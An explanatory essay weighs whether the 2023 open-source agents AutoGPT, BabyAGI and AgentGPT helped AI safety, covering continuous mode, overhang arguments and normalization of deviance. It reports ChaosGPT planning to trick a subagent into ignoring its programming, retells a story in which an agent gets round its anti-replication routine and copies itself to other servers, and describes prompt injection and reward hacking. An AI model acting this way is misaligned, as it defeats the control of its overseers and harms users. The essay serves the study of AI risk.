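# Whether the open-source AI agents of 2023 helped AI safety by failing early

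## What the open-source agents of 2023 were and how they worked

The open-source agents of 2023 were software projects, chiefly AutoGPT, BabyAGI and AgentGPT, that spread from late March of that year. Each ran an existing AI model, usually OpenAI's GPT-4 or its cheaper predecessor GPT-3.5, in a loop so that the model worked toward a goal with little supervision. A few individuals started the projects, volunteers joined them, and anyone could download the code for free. The programs became popular immediately but mostly failed at the tasks people gave them.

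People concerned about AI risk disagreed about whether releasing the agents was good. Some thought it was fortunate that the agents failed early, when they could do little harm. Others thought the projects got the public used to leaving AI running unsupervised and sped up agent development where nobody was responsible for safety. Still others thought the releases changed little either way.

### Language models, agents and scaffolds

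A language model is a computer program that produces text. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing to predict what comes next, and people use it by sending a prompt, such as a question, and reading the reply. Chatbots such as ChatGPT give one reply to each prompt, and a person has to supply every new prompt. The model cannot open a web page or save a file on its own. It also keeps nothing between requests. A chatbot seems to remember the conversation because its software sends the earlier messages along with each new one.

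An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions toward a goal, choosing each one based on the results of earlier ones. To turn a language model into an agent, a programmer writes a scaffold, which is ordinary software that gives the model prompts, memory and tools and runs it in a loop. The model only writes text, but if it uses a fixed format, such as a command's name and the details the command needs, the scaffold can run the command, paste the result into a new prompt and call the model again.

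In an overview of such systems that June, the AI researcher Weng (2023) divided the components around the model into planning (breaking a large task into smaller ones and revising after mistakes), memory and tool use. She also described ReAct, a method by Yao and colleagues in which the model repeatedly writes a thought, writes an action and receives an observation. In their experiments, models did better with this method than when they wrote actions without thoughts. So the central idea came from published research, and the projects of 2023 combined it with a stronger model, a general set of tools and instructions that an amateur could follow.

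### One cycle of AutoGPT

In *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, a post for the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, Chen went through AutoGPT's code and found a modified ReAct loop and surprisingly little else. His running example was a request to plan a daughter's birthday, which mentioned that she likes unicorns.

The user gives the agent a name, a role and up to five goals once, at the start. SiliconANGLE (2023) gave the example of an agent named "RestaurantMappingApp-GPT", whose role is to develop a web app with maps of nearby restaurants and whose goals include writing the back end in Python.

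Next, the scaffold assembles a prompt containing the role and goals, a numbered list of available commands, some constraints, and an instruction to reply only in JSON, a format of labelled fields that ordinary software can read. LangChain, a toolkit for building on language models, includes its own version of AutoGPT, and its documentation shows one such prompt, whose goal is a weather report for San Francisco. One constraint is that the model's short-term memory is limited to about 4,000 words, so it should save anything important to a file immediately. Another line reads: "Your decisions must always be made independently without seeking user assistance."

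The model replies with a short passage of reasoning about what to do next, called its "thoughts", and a single proposed command. For the birthday party, the model reasoned that it should start from earlier notes about the daughter's interests, and it proposed reading a file named "daughter_preferences.txt". It had made up the file, an error typical of the problems users encountered. The scaffold could also send the proposal back to the model in a second call, with a prompt to judge whether the action was good or bad and explain why.

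The program then stops and waits for the user. Under Auto-GPT's early instructions, the user had to type "NEXT COMMAND" after each action to continue, or "exit" to quit. The program added anything else the user typed to later prompts, so the user could correct the agent as well as stop it. A later version shortened the approval to "y" and let the user add a number to approve several commands in a row. A user who approved ten commands this way had seen only the first, because the model had not yet written the other nine.

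Once the user approved a command, ordinary code carried it out. AutoGPT could search the web, visit pages, read and write files, run code the model had written, and start other GPT instances to work on parts of the job. Every command returned text, such as search results, the contents of a file, or an error message.

The scaffold adds that text to a running history and to a longer-term store. By default the store was a file on the user's computer. Users could instead connect a vector database such as Pinecone, which stores each passage as a list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the database can retrieve the ones closest in meaning to what the agent is working on. For the next prompt, the scaffold combines the same goals and commands with as much recent history as fits and any older material it has retrieved. The model reads all this afresh and proposes another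 command. This continues until the model issues the command "finish" or the user stops it.

Each cycle requires at least one paid call to OpenAI, which at the time charged 3 cents per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words) for text sent to GPT-4 and 6 cents for text it produced. A 4,000-word prompt cost about 16 cents, not counting the reply. When asking for donations, the developers said a full day of development could cost up to $20 in these charges.

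### How BabyAGI differed

BabyAGI works from a to-do list and has no menu of commands. According to the project's own description, the script runs an "infinite loop" in which it takes the first task from the list, sends it to the model with the overall objective, stores the answer in Pinecone, and then creates new tasks and reorders the list. Three short functions each call the model with a different prompt, one to execute the task, one to create further tasks based on the result, and one to put the list in order. The whole script was 105 lines long and used GPT-3.5 by default.

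If the objective is to open a bakery and the first task is to list the permits it needs, the execution call returns that list. The creation call takes the list and might return "find the cost of a health permit" and "draft a floor plan", and the prioritization call ranks them. Yohei Nakajima, who wrote the script, told Fast Company Middle East that he had copied his own working day, in which he starts on the first item on a list, adds tasks as he goes and reprioritizes at night.

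AutoGPT's plan sits in the model's running commentary, and the model chooses one concrete action at a time, whereas BabyAGI's plan is an explicit list that the scaffold maintains. More consequentially, Nakajima's original version of BabyAGI did not act on its answers, as Kahn (2023) reported for Fortune in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* The task "find the cost of a health permit" would have produced the model's best guess, without searching. Other developers, including a team at LangChain, soon published versions that did act on the internet. LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide* keeps the same three parts.

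### Who made them, and how fast they spread

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. In Seattle, Nakajima, a partner at the small venture capital firm Untapped Capital, had noticed people using ChatGPT as a start-up "co-founder" to draft business plans and marketing copy. He wondered whether GPT-4 could run the whole company, so he built a prototype and tweeted about it. According to VentureBeat, a tweet of his from 26 March drew over a million views. A friend nicknamed the idea "babyAGI", after artificial general intelligence, the hypothetical AI that could match people in all areas. Nakajima kept the name but disclaimed any suggestion that the agent was AGI. According to the project's documentation, the original agent dates from 28 March, and BabyAGI is a pared-down version of it. The code was released within days. noze's *BabyAGI* gives the date as 3 April, but it is a company blog post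 and not a strong source for the exact day.

Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer based in Edinburgh, uploaded AutoGPT on 30 March. He founded Significant Gravitas, a company that applies video game techniques to other uses.

People have often confused the two men and credited AutoGPT to an investor who could not code. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz made this mistake and then corrected it in *On AutoGPT*, which credits Richards with AutoGPT and explains that the investor had made a similar program, with GPT-4 writing the code. (Mowshowitz calls that program "BabyGPT", and his summary of AutoGPT as something that generates, prioritizes and executes tasks fits BabyAGI better.) Press usage did not help, since Kahn's article uses "AutoGPT" as the name of a whole category that includes BabyAGI. The mix-up matters for judging how easy it was to build an agent. Someone outside the profession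 did build BabyAGI, a working agent loop, in days. Nakajima was new to GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and the page for a later version of BabyAGI describes him as someone who "has never held a job as a developer". The same is not true of AutoGPT, which, unlike BabyAGI, could act on a user's computer.

AgentGPT came out on 8 April and ran in a web browser, so users didn't have to install anything. They named an agent and gave it a goal. Its three developers had day jobs and had been working on agents in their spare time. They released it early when they saw how popular the other two projects were. VentureBeat named two of them, Srijan Subedi and Adam Watkins. The third was probably Asim Shrestha, whose GitHub profile features the project. At launch AgentGPT could not browse the web or use other tools.

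The agents spread unusually fast for open-source software. Nine days after its launch, AgentGPT had more than 14,000 stars on GitHub and, by its developers' count, over 280,000 users. AutoGPT had about 82,000 stars by then, more than PyTorch, the standard library for building AI models. It passed 100,000 on 21 April, when BabyAGI had 12,000, according to Sequoia Capital's *Agents on the Brain*. In 2026 Ecosyste.ms' *AutoGPT* listed about 178,000, so AutoGPT gained more than half of its stars in roughly its first three weeks. A star is a bookmark that takes one click, so the counts are good evidence that developers noticed the idea, but not that they got any use out of it.

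### Continuous mode and ChaosGPT

AutoGPT asked for approval by default, but users could turn this off by adding "--continuous" to the command that started the program. In this continuous mode, the program executed every command the model proposed. Richards and his contributors marked the option with a skull and advised against it, writing that it was "potentially dangerous" and might lead the AI to run forever or take actions the user would not normally authorize. Later documentation repeated the warning, with "NOT recommended" partly in capitals. The developers also suggested using a virtual machine, a sealed-off simulated computer, for work that needed high security, and disclaimed all liability for what the program did.

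BabyAGI's loop had no approval step, but as first published the program could do little besides write text and incur charges. The same was true of AgentGPT without its tools. Of the three programs in their original form, only AutoGPT in continuous mode acted on the outside world without asking for approval.

Within a week of AutoGPT's release, someone had given a modified copy of it the goal of destroying humanity. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* describes the copy, which ran on GPT-3.5 in continuous mode and which a user had assigned the role of a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI". Its other four goals were to dominate the world, spread chaos, control people through manipulation and attain immortality.

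ChaosGPT searched Google for the most destructive weapons and found the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear device that the Soviet Union tested in 1961. Its written reasoning was that it needed more power before it could have such a weapon, and that it should get that power by manipulating people on Twitter, within the law. According to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’*, ChaosGPT then started a second agent, also on GPT-3.5, to research weapons. The second agent replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT planned to trick it into ignoring its programming, and when that failed, went back to searching Google. When Vice published its article, the run's only effect on the world had been two tweets from an account with 19 followers. The video of the run got over 119,000 views in a week, according to Know Your Meme.

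ChaosGPT is weak evidence about the inclinations of AI agents, because a person wrote its goals. (Apparently the same model both played along and refused, which suggests that the role assigned in the prompt made much of the difference.) The episode does provide evidence about users, since six days after Richards uploaded AutoGPT, somebody had given it about the worst instruction available, with the approval step turned off. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* argued at the time that ChaosGPT had neither the intelligence nor the means to do damage, but that if anyone ever builds a system that has both, a single person is enough to misdirect it.

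### What the wave revealed and what it caused

Whether the open-source agents of 2023 helped AI safety depends first on what they revealed. Thousands of people watched GPT-4 fail as an agent. Researchers and governments may have learned something new from those failures, or something that stopped being true once the models improved.

Whether the agents helped safety also depends on what the wave caused, compared with what would have happened that spring if Richards and Nakajima had not released their code. Zvi thought the release was good because it worked against an agent overhang, a gap between what existing models could do as agents and what anyone had built, which could close suddenly. The Center for AI Safety saw the same programs as a step toward dangerous deployment because they limited human oversight. Both judgments assume that the wave changed what people later built or how they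 ran it. If the large AI companies were going to build agents on the same schedule anyway, the wave could have revealed a good deal and changed nothing.

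## The case that early agents made later ones safer

The argument that the early agents helped rests on the assumption that someone would eventually build agents out of language models. Zvi put it most directly in April 2023. That summer Paul Christiano, who then led the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, gave a more cautious, quantitative version. Others argued that agents like AutoGPT were safer than the alternatives because users could read their plans and the company supplying the model could cut an agent off.

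### Starting with weak agents

Zvi would have preferred a world without AI agents. His Plan A is to keep models to answering questions. A very capable model could explain how to build safe fusion power plants, for example, but would take no steps to build one. People could use such answers to become better informed before deciding what kinds of agents to create. He isn't sure this is technically possible, because a model that learns to predict human writing also learns how people pursue goals, and it might start pursuing some itself. Even if it is possible, he thinks Plan A fails because anyone can wrap code around a question-answering model and make it an agent.

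In his Plan B, he argues that people will turn language models into agents whatever anyone else wants, so it is better that they start with the models of 2023, which can do little damage. In his view, agents' abilities will then grow gradually as models and scaffolds improve, so early failures will act as warnings ("fire alarms", as he calls them) and people will have chances to correct their mistakes.

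The danger he wanted to avoid is an agent overhang. Suppose programmers had not built agents with GPT-4, and AI companies had trained two more generations of models for use only as chatbots. If someone then wrote a good scaffold, the public would have agents based on a far more capable model within days, and nobody would have any experience of controlling weaker ones. The change could be this quick because a scaffold is ordinary software. Second Thoughts' *45 Thoughts About Agents*, a 2026 newsletter article, points out that new models come out months apart, while Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sometimes has several releases in one day.

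*LLMs as a Planning Overhang*, a forum post, describes another way the gradual stage could be lost. People might once have hoped that the first goal-seeking AIs would be poor planners with about as much influence as an unimportant person. But if good planning models already exist when those agents appear, the agents can get plans from them. So each improvement in chatbots before agents arrive makes the first agents more dangerous. That is a reason to start building agents early, as Zvi wanted. If a ban on agents could be kept in place, it would also be a reason to ban them, a response the post raises.

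### Whether people would have built agents anyway

Plan B depends on the claim that people will build agents whatever anyone wants. If the world could do without agents altogether, the fact that weak ones are less dangerous than strong ones is no reason to build them. If governments or AI companies could have kept agents from appearing, then encouraging AutoGPT meant giving up Plan A for nothing.

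As evidence, Zvi mostly cited how quickly AutoGPT and then ChaosGPT had appeared. He wrote that asking people not to build agents "Didn't go great." A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, argued that asking is very unlikely to work because the reward for building a working agent is large, and every person able to build one would have to be persuaded not to.

Sarah Constantin, whose essay Zvi was answering, doubted that the reward was so large. She agreed that a powerful, goal-driven AI would threaten humanity's existence, but she didn't expect one in the 2020s and thought one unlikely in the 2030s. Her reasons were that language models lacked abilities such as reasoning about cause and effect, and that the financial incentives to develop those abilities were fairly weak. Zvi was confident that she was wrong about the incentives. He argued that a working agent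 would be so useful that people would keep trying to build one, and would fail only if the problem was very hard. He was right about the demand, since a leading AI company sells an agent, Claude Code. That doesn't settle whether the companies would have built agents without AutoGPT's example.

Zvi's argument depends as much on when agents would have arrived without AutoGPT as on whether they were inevitable. If someone else would have published an equivalent program in April 2023, Richards gave the world almost no early experience with agents by uploading AutoGPT. If nobody would have done so for many years, he gave it a lot of experience, but he also cut short a period in which governments and companies might have agreed to keep agents off the market. The argument is strongest between these cases, if agents were certain to come but would have come late enough to run on much stronger models.

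Another difficulty is that the agents mostly failed. An overhang shrinks when people learn to get more out of the models they already have, and a scaffold that sends the model in circles gets little out of it. One LessWrong commenter, who expected a sudden jump in ability, argued that the public attempts had not reduced the overhang because basically none of them worked. Zvi thought this would change soon, because nobody had yet tried the obvious fixes for looping and distraction. As people tinkered, they would learn which problems came from the model and which only needed a better scaffold. Even failed tinkering would be informative, because if thousands of people tried to improve the scaffolds and GPT-4 still made a poor agent, the overhang was probably smaller than it had seemed.

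Plan B also depends on people noticing the warnings. Shortly before, Zvi had written that if such a program could already do major damage, it was better to find out right away, because the damage would be worse later. He proposed experiments, such as telling an agent in an online game to collect as much gold as possible and seeing whether it took over the game. Amjad Masad, who runs the coding company Replit, had suggested that the ultimate test of an agent is whether it can make money. Zvi asked whether anyone would commit in advance to being worried if an agent passed that test, and if not, what would worry them.

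A commenter under Zvi's post expected small accidents to create pressure for safety. People who set no spending limit on their agents would lose money. When an agent harmed somebody else, the press would make a scandal of it, and users would feel they had to run safer agents. As the accidents got more sophisticated, people would take the possibility of a large one more seriously. The commenter didn't know whether any of this would matter in the end.

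### Christiano's arithmetic

Christiano was also concerned with how much time people would have to prepare. In 2023 companies were investing billions of dollars in larger models. He reasoned that if they invested only millions in agents, and agents mattered a lot to overall performance, a small further investment could improve AI dramatically at any time. He compared this to "dry tinder". If developers made the easy improvements early, progress would be slower later, when they had stronger reasons to hurry.

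Christiano guessed that if better agents speed up AI by one day now, progress will later slow by half a day. The clawback is the share of the speed-up offset in this way, so his guess was 0.5, though he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9. He also guessed that an extra day for technical safety research is about twice as valuable once AI systems are very powerful, and in many cases much more, because researchers will then be able to study failures in systems that resemble the ones they worry about.

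He didn't write the calculation out as a formula, but it is a simple one. Speeding AI up by a day costs one day of preparation now. It returns a fraction of a day later, and time then is worth more. Counting in present days:

net value per day gained = (clawback × relative value of later time) − 1

| Clawback | Net value if a later day is worth 2 present days | Net value if a later day is worth 4 present days |
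|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

Christiano's own guesses imply a net effect of exactly zero. If better agents bring powerful AI forward by ten days, people lose ten days of preparation now and regain five later, when each day is worth twice as much. Nobody has measured the fraction of lost time that is regained, called the clawback, and the trade is clearly bad if it is 0.2 and clearly good if it is 0.9.

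The table has a column for four present days because Christiano thought the value of time was rising especially fast for policy. Governments respond mainly to what AI can already do, so he considered one extra day for policy in 2023 much better than two extra days a few years earlier, and he expected the value of a day to double several more times. If a later day is worth four present ones, the speed-up is worthwhile at any clawback above 0.25.

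It isn't obvious that there should be any clawback. Christiano pointed out that the average clawback across all the inputs to AI progress must be zero, because if everything sped up by one day, powerful AI would come exactly one day sooner. He expected it to be above zero in areas that get little investment, since those can expand easily later, and below zero in areas that already get a lot. By that reasoning, it was above zero for agents, and probably for all AI software, and well below zero for computer chips. He imagined that humanity had trained GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, using more researchers and a larger number of worse computers. People would have had the model a decade early, but with much less room left to increase spending, so further progress would have been harder. He thought that world would have been safer.

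Some people think acceleration builds on itself instead. One reply to Christiano was that developers who work on agents now get better at building them, and will make better use of stronger models when those arrive. He knew the general argument and thought that both theory and the last ten years of AI counted against it, though he admitted the issue wasn't completely straightforward. If he is wrong, the clawback could be negative. With a clawback of −0.2, and later time worth twice as much as present time, each day of acceleration loses the equivalent of 1.4 present days.

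The formula leaves out some things that Christiano counted. Successful agents attract money to AI in general, including to larger models, which leaves less time to prepare. But he also thought agents made of readable steps were safer than the other systems people might build. The formula also gives a value per day, so if AutoGPT didn't make agents arrive any sooner, the total is zero whatever the clawback.

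Christiano was ambivalent about speeding up the development of agents, though he tentatively guessed that it was good on balance. He strongly discouraged anyone from doing it as a way to reduce risk, because researchers trying to make AI more capable were already looking for the same improvements and people worried about safety could achieve more elsewhere.

### Plans that people can read

Because AutoGPT's reasoning and commands are in English, an attentive user could catch a mistake like the made-up birthday file before approving the command. Christiano thought this readability made such agents an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. So did the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, in a 2023 essay for a contest about AI risk.

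Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compared these agents with systems that developers train by rewarding a measurable result. Such a system can find a way to get the reward without doing the job, which is called reward hacking. In one experiment they describe, researchers wanted an AI to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it according to the height of the red brick's underside. It learned to flip the red brick over. With a language model, the researchers could have written "put the red brick on top of the blue brick", and GPT-4 knows that people don't mean flipping the brick over. A language-model agent would also store its goals and plans as English sentences, so a person, or even a weaker AI, could check them for signs that it was seeking power and shut it down if there were any.

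Christiano similarly reasoned that an agent like AutoGPT takes individual steps that a person who understood the goal would approve of, so the model's knowledge of what people want affects every step. He also thought that a better scaffold lets developers reach a given level of ability with a weaker model, and that weaker models are less likely to learn to deceive the people training them. He expected that such agents might become as useful as humans before any serious reward hacking appeared.

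Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini tried to put a number on the benefit. They started from an estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which implies about a 10 percent chance that AI with human-level general intelligence leads to a catastrophe in which people lose control. The 10 percent comes from multiplying four probabilities:

- 0.4 that safe systems are much harder to build than equally capable systems that seek power
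- 0.65 that some systems then encounter situations in which they do seek power
- 0.4 that this grows until humanity permanently loses control
- 0.95 that losing control in this way is an existential catastrophe

They argued that agents with readable plans moderately lower the 0.65 and very substantially lower both of the 0.4s. If that means halving the 0.65 and dividing the 0.4s by ten, the overall risk falls to about 0.05 percent. If it means taking a quarter off the 0.65 and halving the 0.4s, the risk falls to about 1.9 percent. These results differ by a factor of nearly forty only because "moderately" and "very substantially" can be read differently. The numbers help show where the argument applies, but they aren't evidence for it.

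One worry is that a more advanced model inside the agent could have goals of its own and write plans that secretly serve them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answered that nobody tells the model its outputs drive an agent, so it has no reason to mislead anyone. That isn't true of AutoGPT, whose prompt listed the commands the model could use. They also said that the model could carry out a long-term plan only by storing it in the agent's memory, where it wouldn't be secret.

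That second answer works only if the written reasoning is accurate and somebody checks it. Turpin and colleagues had found that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, an early Anthropic model, were sometimes swayed by a hint in the prompt but didn't mention it when explaining their answers. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini tried similar prompts on GPT-4 and didn't see the problem. In continuous mode, nothing checks the plan before the program acts on it unless the user has set up another program to do so.

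Readability also depends on how developers build agents. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied to Christiano that developers would move to end-to-end training, which rewards a model for completing whole tasks, and that the resulting agents would not be particularly easy to check.

### The company's stop button

AutoGPT's code was public, but GPT-4 was not, so the program could use the model only through OpenAI's API (application programming interface), which lets outside software send requests to the company's models. If OpenAI cut off access, AutoGPT would have no model output to act on.

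A LessWrong commenter argued that agents like AutoGPT were more likely to give a useful warning because they depended on OpenAI's API. Suppose a later version breaks into a supercomputer, or tricks a company's IT staff over email, while pursuing some other goal. OpenAI could stop it by banning it from the API, and the scare might lead countries to sign treaties against training larger models. An agent running on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, couldn't be stopped this way. It could keep starting copies of itself without attracting attention, and by the time people were frightened it might be too late. The commenter didn't think a disaster would be good, and only hoped that the first one would be survivable.

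The button works only if OpenAI notices the agent and works out which accounts it is using, and in the commenter's own scenario the agent might get hold of more API keys, the codes that identify an account. *The Agency Overhang*, another forum post from the spring of 2023, points out that people were building scaffolds to work with any model. A user whom OpenAI has banned can therefore connect the same scaffold to another company's model or to an open-weight one. This means a company can stop a dangerous agent only while no model outside its control is good enough to run it. In 2023 this ability made it less risky to let the public experiment with GPT-4, but it was not a reason to want the experiments.

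### Releasing agents or only studying them

*The Agency Overhang* agrees with Zvi that the gap between models and agents is dangerous but rejects his remedy. Improving scaffolds can keep the gap from growing, but so can not training stronger models, which the post recommends. It proposes pausing large training runs and studying agents based on weak models such as GPT-3, under tight security and without publishing what the agents can do. Researchers would move up to GPT-4 only after showing that they understood the weaker systems.

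The post objects to AutoGPT because GPT-4 was already better than people at several important things, so the public wasn't experimenting with a weak model. Improving a scaffold also takes little computing power, and people were already trying to get AutoGPT to improve itself. The post didn't expect this to work yet, but nobody knew when it would. These objections are reasonable if a pause is possible. But a pause requires AI companies to stop training larger models and the public to stop tinkering, so it fails if Zvi is right that people won't hold back.

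Even if Christiano is right, a lot of what he wanted to learn doesn't require a public release. A laboratory can put an agent in a game, or test whether it can make money, before anyone else has access to it. A commenter on his post used ChaosGPT as an example. If someone is going to build such an agent soon, it's better for evaluators to try it first, carefully and in a controlled environment. If nobody else is going to build it, evaluators probably shouldn't either.

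Unlike a controlled test, a public release shows what strangers will ask an agent to do, which no laboratory would have fully guessed, and it can alarm people who don't read research papers. Zvi's argument about warnings therefore supports releasing agents, provided people act on the warnings. The clawback also requires improvements to become widely known, because others can still discover an improvement later if one laboratory keeps it secret. But by Christiano's own guesses, the benefit only cancels the harm.

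The argument from readable plans is about which kind of agent to build, and it applies equally to agents that are never released. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini said their recommendation was "not to improve agential capabilities". They thought it might be safer to avoid agents altogether, but that anyone who invested in them should choose the kind with readable plans.

Christiano mainly wanted evaluators to publish more. He favored sharing test tasks, results and descriptions of what agents did well and badly, even if this revealed small improvements in how to build them. He made what he called a wild guess that the benefits of sharing information about AI capabilities were five to ten times greater than the harm from faster progress. People who build models already have a good sense of what the models can do, so the information would mostly help everyone else, including governments. The evaluations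 team at his center had just described some of its tests of agents based on GPT-4 and Claude, but had left out the transcripts and the details of the agents, and he thought it should eventually share considerably more. AutoGPT's users had the transcripts and the code but no common set of tasks, so they could see that an agent had failed but not how often agents failed or whether a better scaffold would have helped.

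## The case that early agents made unsupervised AI normal and came without oversight

Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), saw the same programs that April and was frightened. His post *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* lists ten predictions he wrote quickly, with his "head spinning". "Agentized LLMs" is his term for large language models turned into agents. He called easily built agents "terrible news for capabilities" and predicted an internet full of bots within a year. This made the problem of controlling AI much more urgent.

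Herd was struck by how little work the programs had taken. He said BabyAGI took about three days and GPT-4 wrote all the code, and he reasoned that improvements would probably be easy too. He admitted that the existing programs seemed limited and error-prone, but he thought the loop gave the model abilities that human thinking relies on, such as directing itself, reflecting on its work and remembering what it has done. Herd concluded from the ease of building agents that there was less time left, whereas Zvi had concluded that agents were inevitable and that people should start with weak ones.

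He also expected there to be many agents with many owners. Anyone could start one, whether to manage their social media or to try to destroy humanity, and the agents on sale would get smarter every year. He believed that attacking is easier than defending, so nobody could hold off hostile agents forever. His remedy was very strong global monitoring, including breaking all encryption. That would be an enormous sacrifice, which suggests he thought ordinary rules could do little once anyone could run an agent.

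Herd also saw benefits. Like Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, he thought agents reasoning in English might make important parts of alignment much easier than most people had assumed. He didn't think this solved the problem, because someone still has to choose a good goal, and an agent can misread its goal or lose it among its subtasks. He objected strongly to a suggestion that every agent have the top-level goal of reducing suffering, which an agent could achieve by killing everyone who can suffer. He also expected watching agents think to change public opinion, which is close to Zvi's hope for early warnings.

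In a later comment, after companies had released models trained to reason step by step, Herd said progress had been a bit slower than he expected. Ordinary models had reasoned worse than he thought they would, agents had trouble reading web pages without vision, and developers had been more interested in better models than in better agents. The first two obstacles were limits of the models, which volunteers writing scaffolds could do little about. His original fear depended on scaffold improvements being both easy and powerful, and by his later account they weren't powerful enough.

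### Removing the person from each step

The Center for AI Safety accepted that AutoGPT planned badly and repeated its mistakes. But it was concerned that people have less chance to stop a bad action when the user supplies only a goal and the program does the rest, an objection that doesn't depend on how fast agents improve.

The newsletter used ChaosGPT to illustrate the "unilateralist's curse", since one person is enough to misdirect a dangerous AI. When many people can each act alone, the outcome depends on the most reckless of them. If one person in 10,000 would give an agent a destructive goal, and 100,000 people have the agent, about ten of them will do it. An agent could also take harmful steps toward a harmless goal set by a well-meaning user. The newsletter described research in which language models playing text-based games often deceived others or sought power.

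### How open agents could start a race

A short story written at the 2023 AI Safety Camp, a program in which small teams work on AI safety projects, imagines how open-source agents might lead to disaster. Volunteers build on AutoGPT and BabyAGI, and soon thousands of specialized agents are managing people's money, social media and small businesses. One financial adviser loses its users a lot of money, and criminals use other agents for fraud. The volunteers build fraud detectors and carry on. The leading AI companies fear that the volunteers will overtake them, so they rush to build AGI despite warnings from safety experts. The volunteers, who have less computing power, then work harder on their scaffolds, and small groups start testing new ones in private before publishing them.

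One group writes an agent that can edit its own scaffold. The developers think most predictions of AI doom are exaggerated, but they add a routine to stop the agent from running several copies of itself, and they test it in a closed environment with a mid-sized model. It seems to work. Then they connect the agent to the open network, where it can use better models and other people's agents, and they check on it only now and then. The agent treats the routine as a bug and gets an outside model to help it get around the routine. By the time a developer turns off the server, copies are running elsewhere. The AI companies shut off their APIs for a while, but this doesn't stop the agents, because some have already copied medium-sized models to other servers and they no longer need the companies.

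The developers in the story test their agent with one set of tools but run it with another. This mistake is realistic, because a scaffold's abilities change whenever someone connects it to a new model or service, and nobody is required to repeat the tests.

The link between volunteers and companies is weaker, because the story has the companies feel the pressure without giving evidence that real ones would. Its authors said it was an example, not a prediction, and listed assumptions that were "by no means certain". One was that the open agents would succeed well enough to become a major movement. The authors wrote that the events would be implausible if the agents mostly disappointed people and the hype around AutoGPT faded quickly. They also assumed that no leading company would build AGI first, and admitted to speculating about how far an agent could improve itself.

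The original agents did mostly disappoint people. The notice on *AutoGPT Classic*, the early version of the program, now calls it an unsupported experiment that has concluded its initial research phase, and directs users to a newer AutoGPT platform. So by its authors' own test, the story is a poor guide to what the 2023 projects led to. A race between companies could still produce the same testing failures, but volunteers wouldn't have started that race.

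### Normalization of deviance

People could also get used to unsupervised agents without any race, because a risky practice can come to seem acceptable when it hasn't yet caused a disaster. The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term "normalization of deviance" for this process in her 1996 book on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. An O-ring, one of the rubber seals between sections of the booster rockets, had let hot gas escape. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that engineers at the company that built the boosters had advised against launching below 53°F. It was 36°F that morning, and managers overruled them.

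Vaughan at first expected to find that managers had broken safety rules to stay on schedule. She told Davies in an interview for *Times Higher Education* that she had made "a tremendous mistake". The actions that looked like violations were consistent with NASA's rules. According to *Astronomy*, engineers had known about problems with the seals since the late 1970s and had fixed each one as it appeared. Because the shuttle kept coming back, they came to consider the seals an acceptable risk.

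In Vaughan's account, NASA repeated the same steps. A flight showed signs of danger, NASA officially acknowledged them, engineers reviewed the evidence, officials accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. The next review then compared any new damage with what the last one had accepted rather than with the original standard. NASA's tolerance for damage rose a little each time without anyone deciding to raise it. In the ASA Culture Section's *Four Questions for Diane Vaughan* (2018), she says the belief in acceptable risk formed in the small group working on the problem, while the wider "culture of production" pushed it forward.

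The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied the idea to AI in a 2025 essay, and Willison (2025) quoted and endorsed it in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Rehberger was especially concerned about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page, and the model follows them. A company lets an agent act on untrusted text, and most of the time nothing goes wrong, so the company relaxes its checks or drops human review altogether. In Rehberger's view, the company has mistaken the absence of a successful attack for security.

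In *2025*, his review of the year, the software developer Simon Willison wrote that he runs coding agents without approving their actions "all the time", although he knows the risks well. He says the problem is that he hasn't come to harm yet. He does it because an agent that doesn't keep asking for permission feels like a completely different product. The philosopher Seth Lazar described the same conflict earlier, in *Frontier AI Ethics* (2024). He imagined an assistant that sorts a user's email. An attacker who hijacked it could have it forward all the user's private mail, but if it needs permission before every action, it loses much of the benefit of automation. People therefore have a reason to drop the approval step as soon as the agent is any good.

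### What 2023 would need to have in common with Challenger

Running AutoGPT unsupervised deviated from a standard, since the program asked for approval by default and its developers warned against continuous mode. But the standard was only days old, nobody enforced it, and the developers undercut it. They described the program as one of the first examples of GPT-4 "running fully autonomously" and asked for donations to help make it more autonomous. A user could reasonably conclude that approving each command was a temporary nuisance.

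People would also have had to treat uneventful runs as evidence of safety. Many runs in 2023 were uneventful, but mostly because the agent got nothing done, whereas the shuttle came back after completing its missions. A user whose agent spends an hour repeating a search learns mainly that the agent is useless, and probably stops running it. It would be worrying if the user also learned that leaving an agent alone does no harm, and still believed it when a better one came out. Some users did take risks for convenience. A LessWrong commenter had watched someone run AutoGPT with administrator rights, which let a program change almost anything on a computer, because it wouldn't work on that machine otherwise. This is only one anecdote, though, and it doesn't include what the person did later.

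The habit would then have had to reach the people who built and ran stronger agents. At NASA, the same organization reviewed the same part for years, and each decision became the baseline for the next. AutoGPT's users were mostly strangers, but a habit could still spread through default settings and warnings that one project copies from another. Some wording did spread this way. The *Disclaimer* in gpt-engineer, a project that has models write software, matches AutoGPT's almost word for word. But this shows only that the developers wanted the same legal protection, not that their users ran agents unsupervised because AutoGPT's users had.

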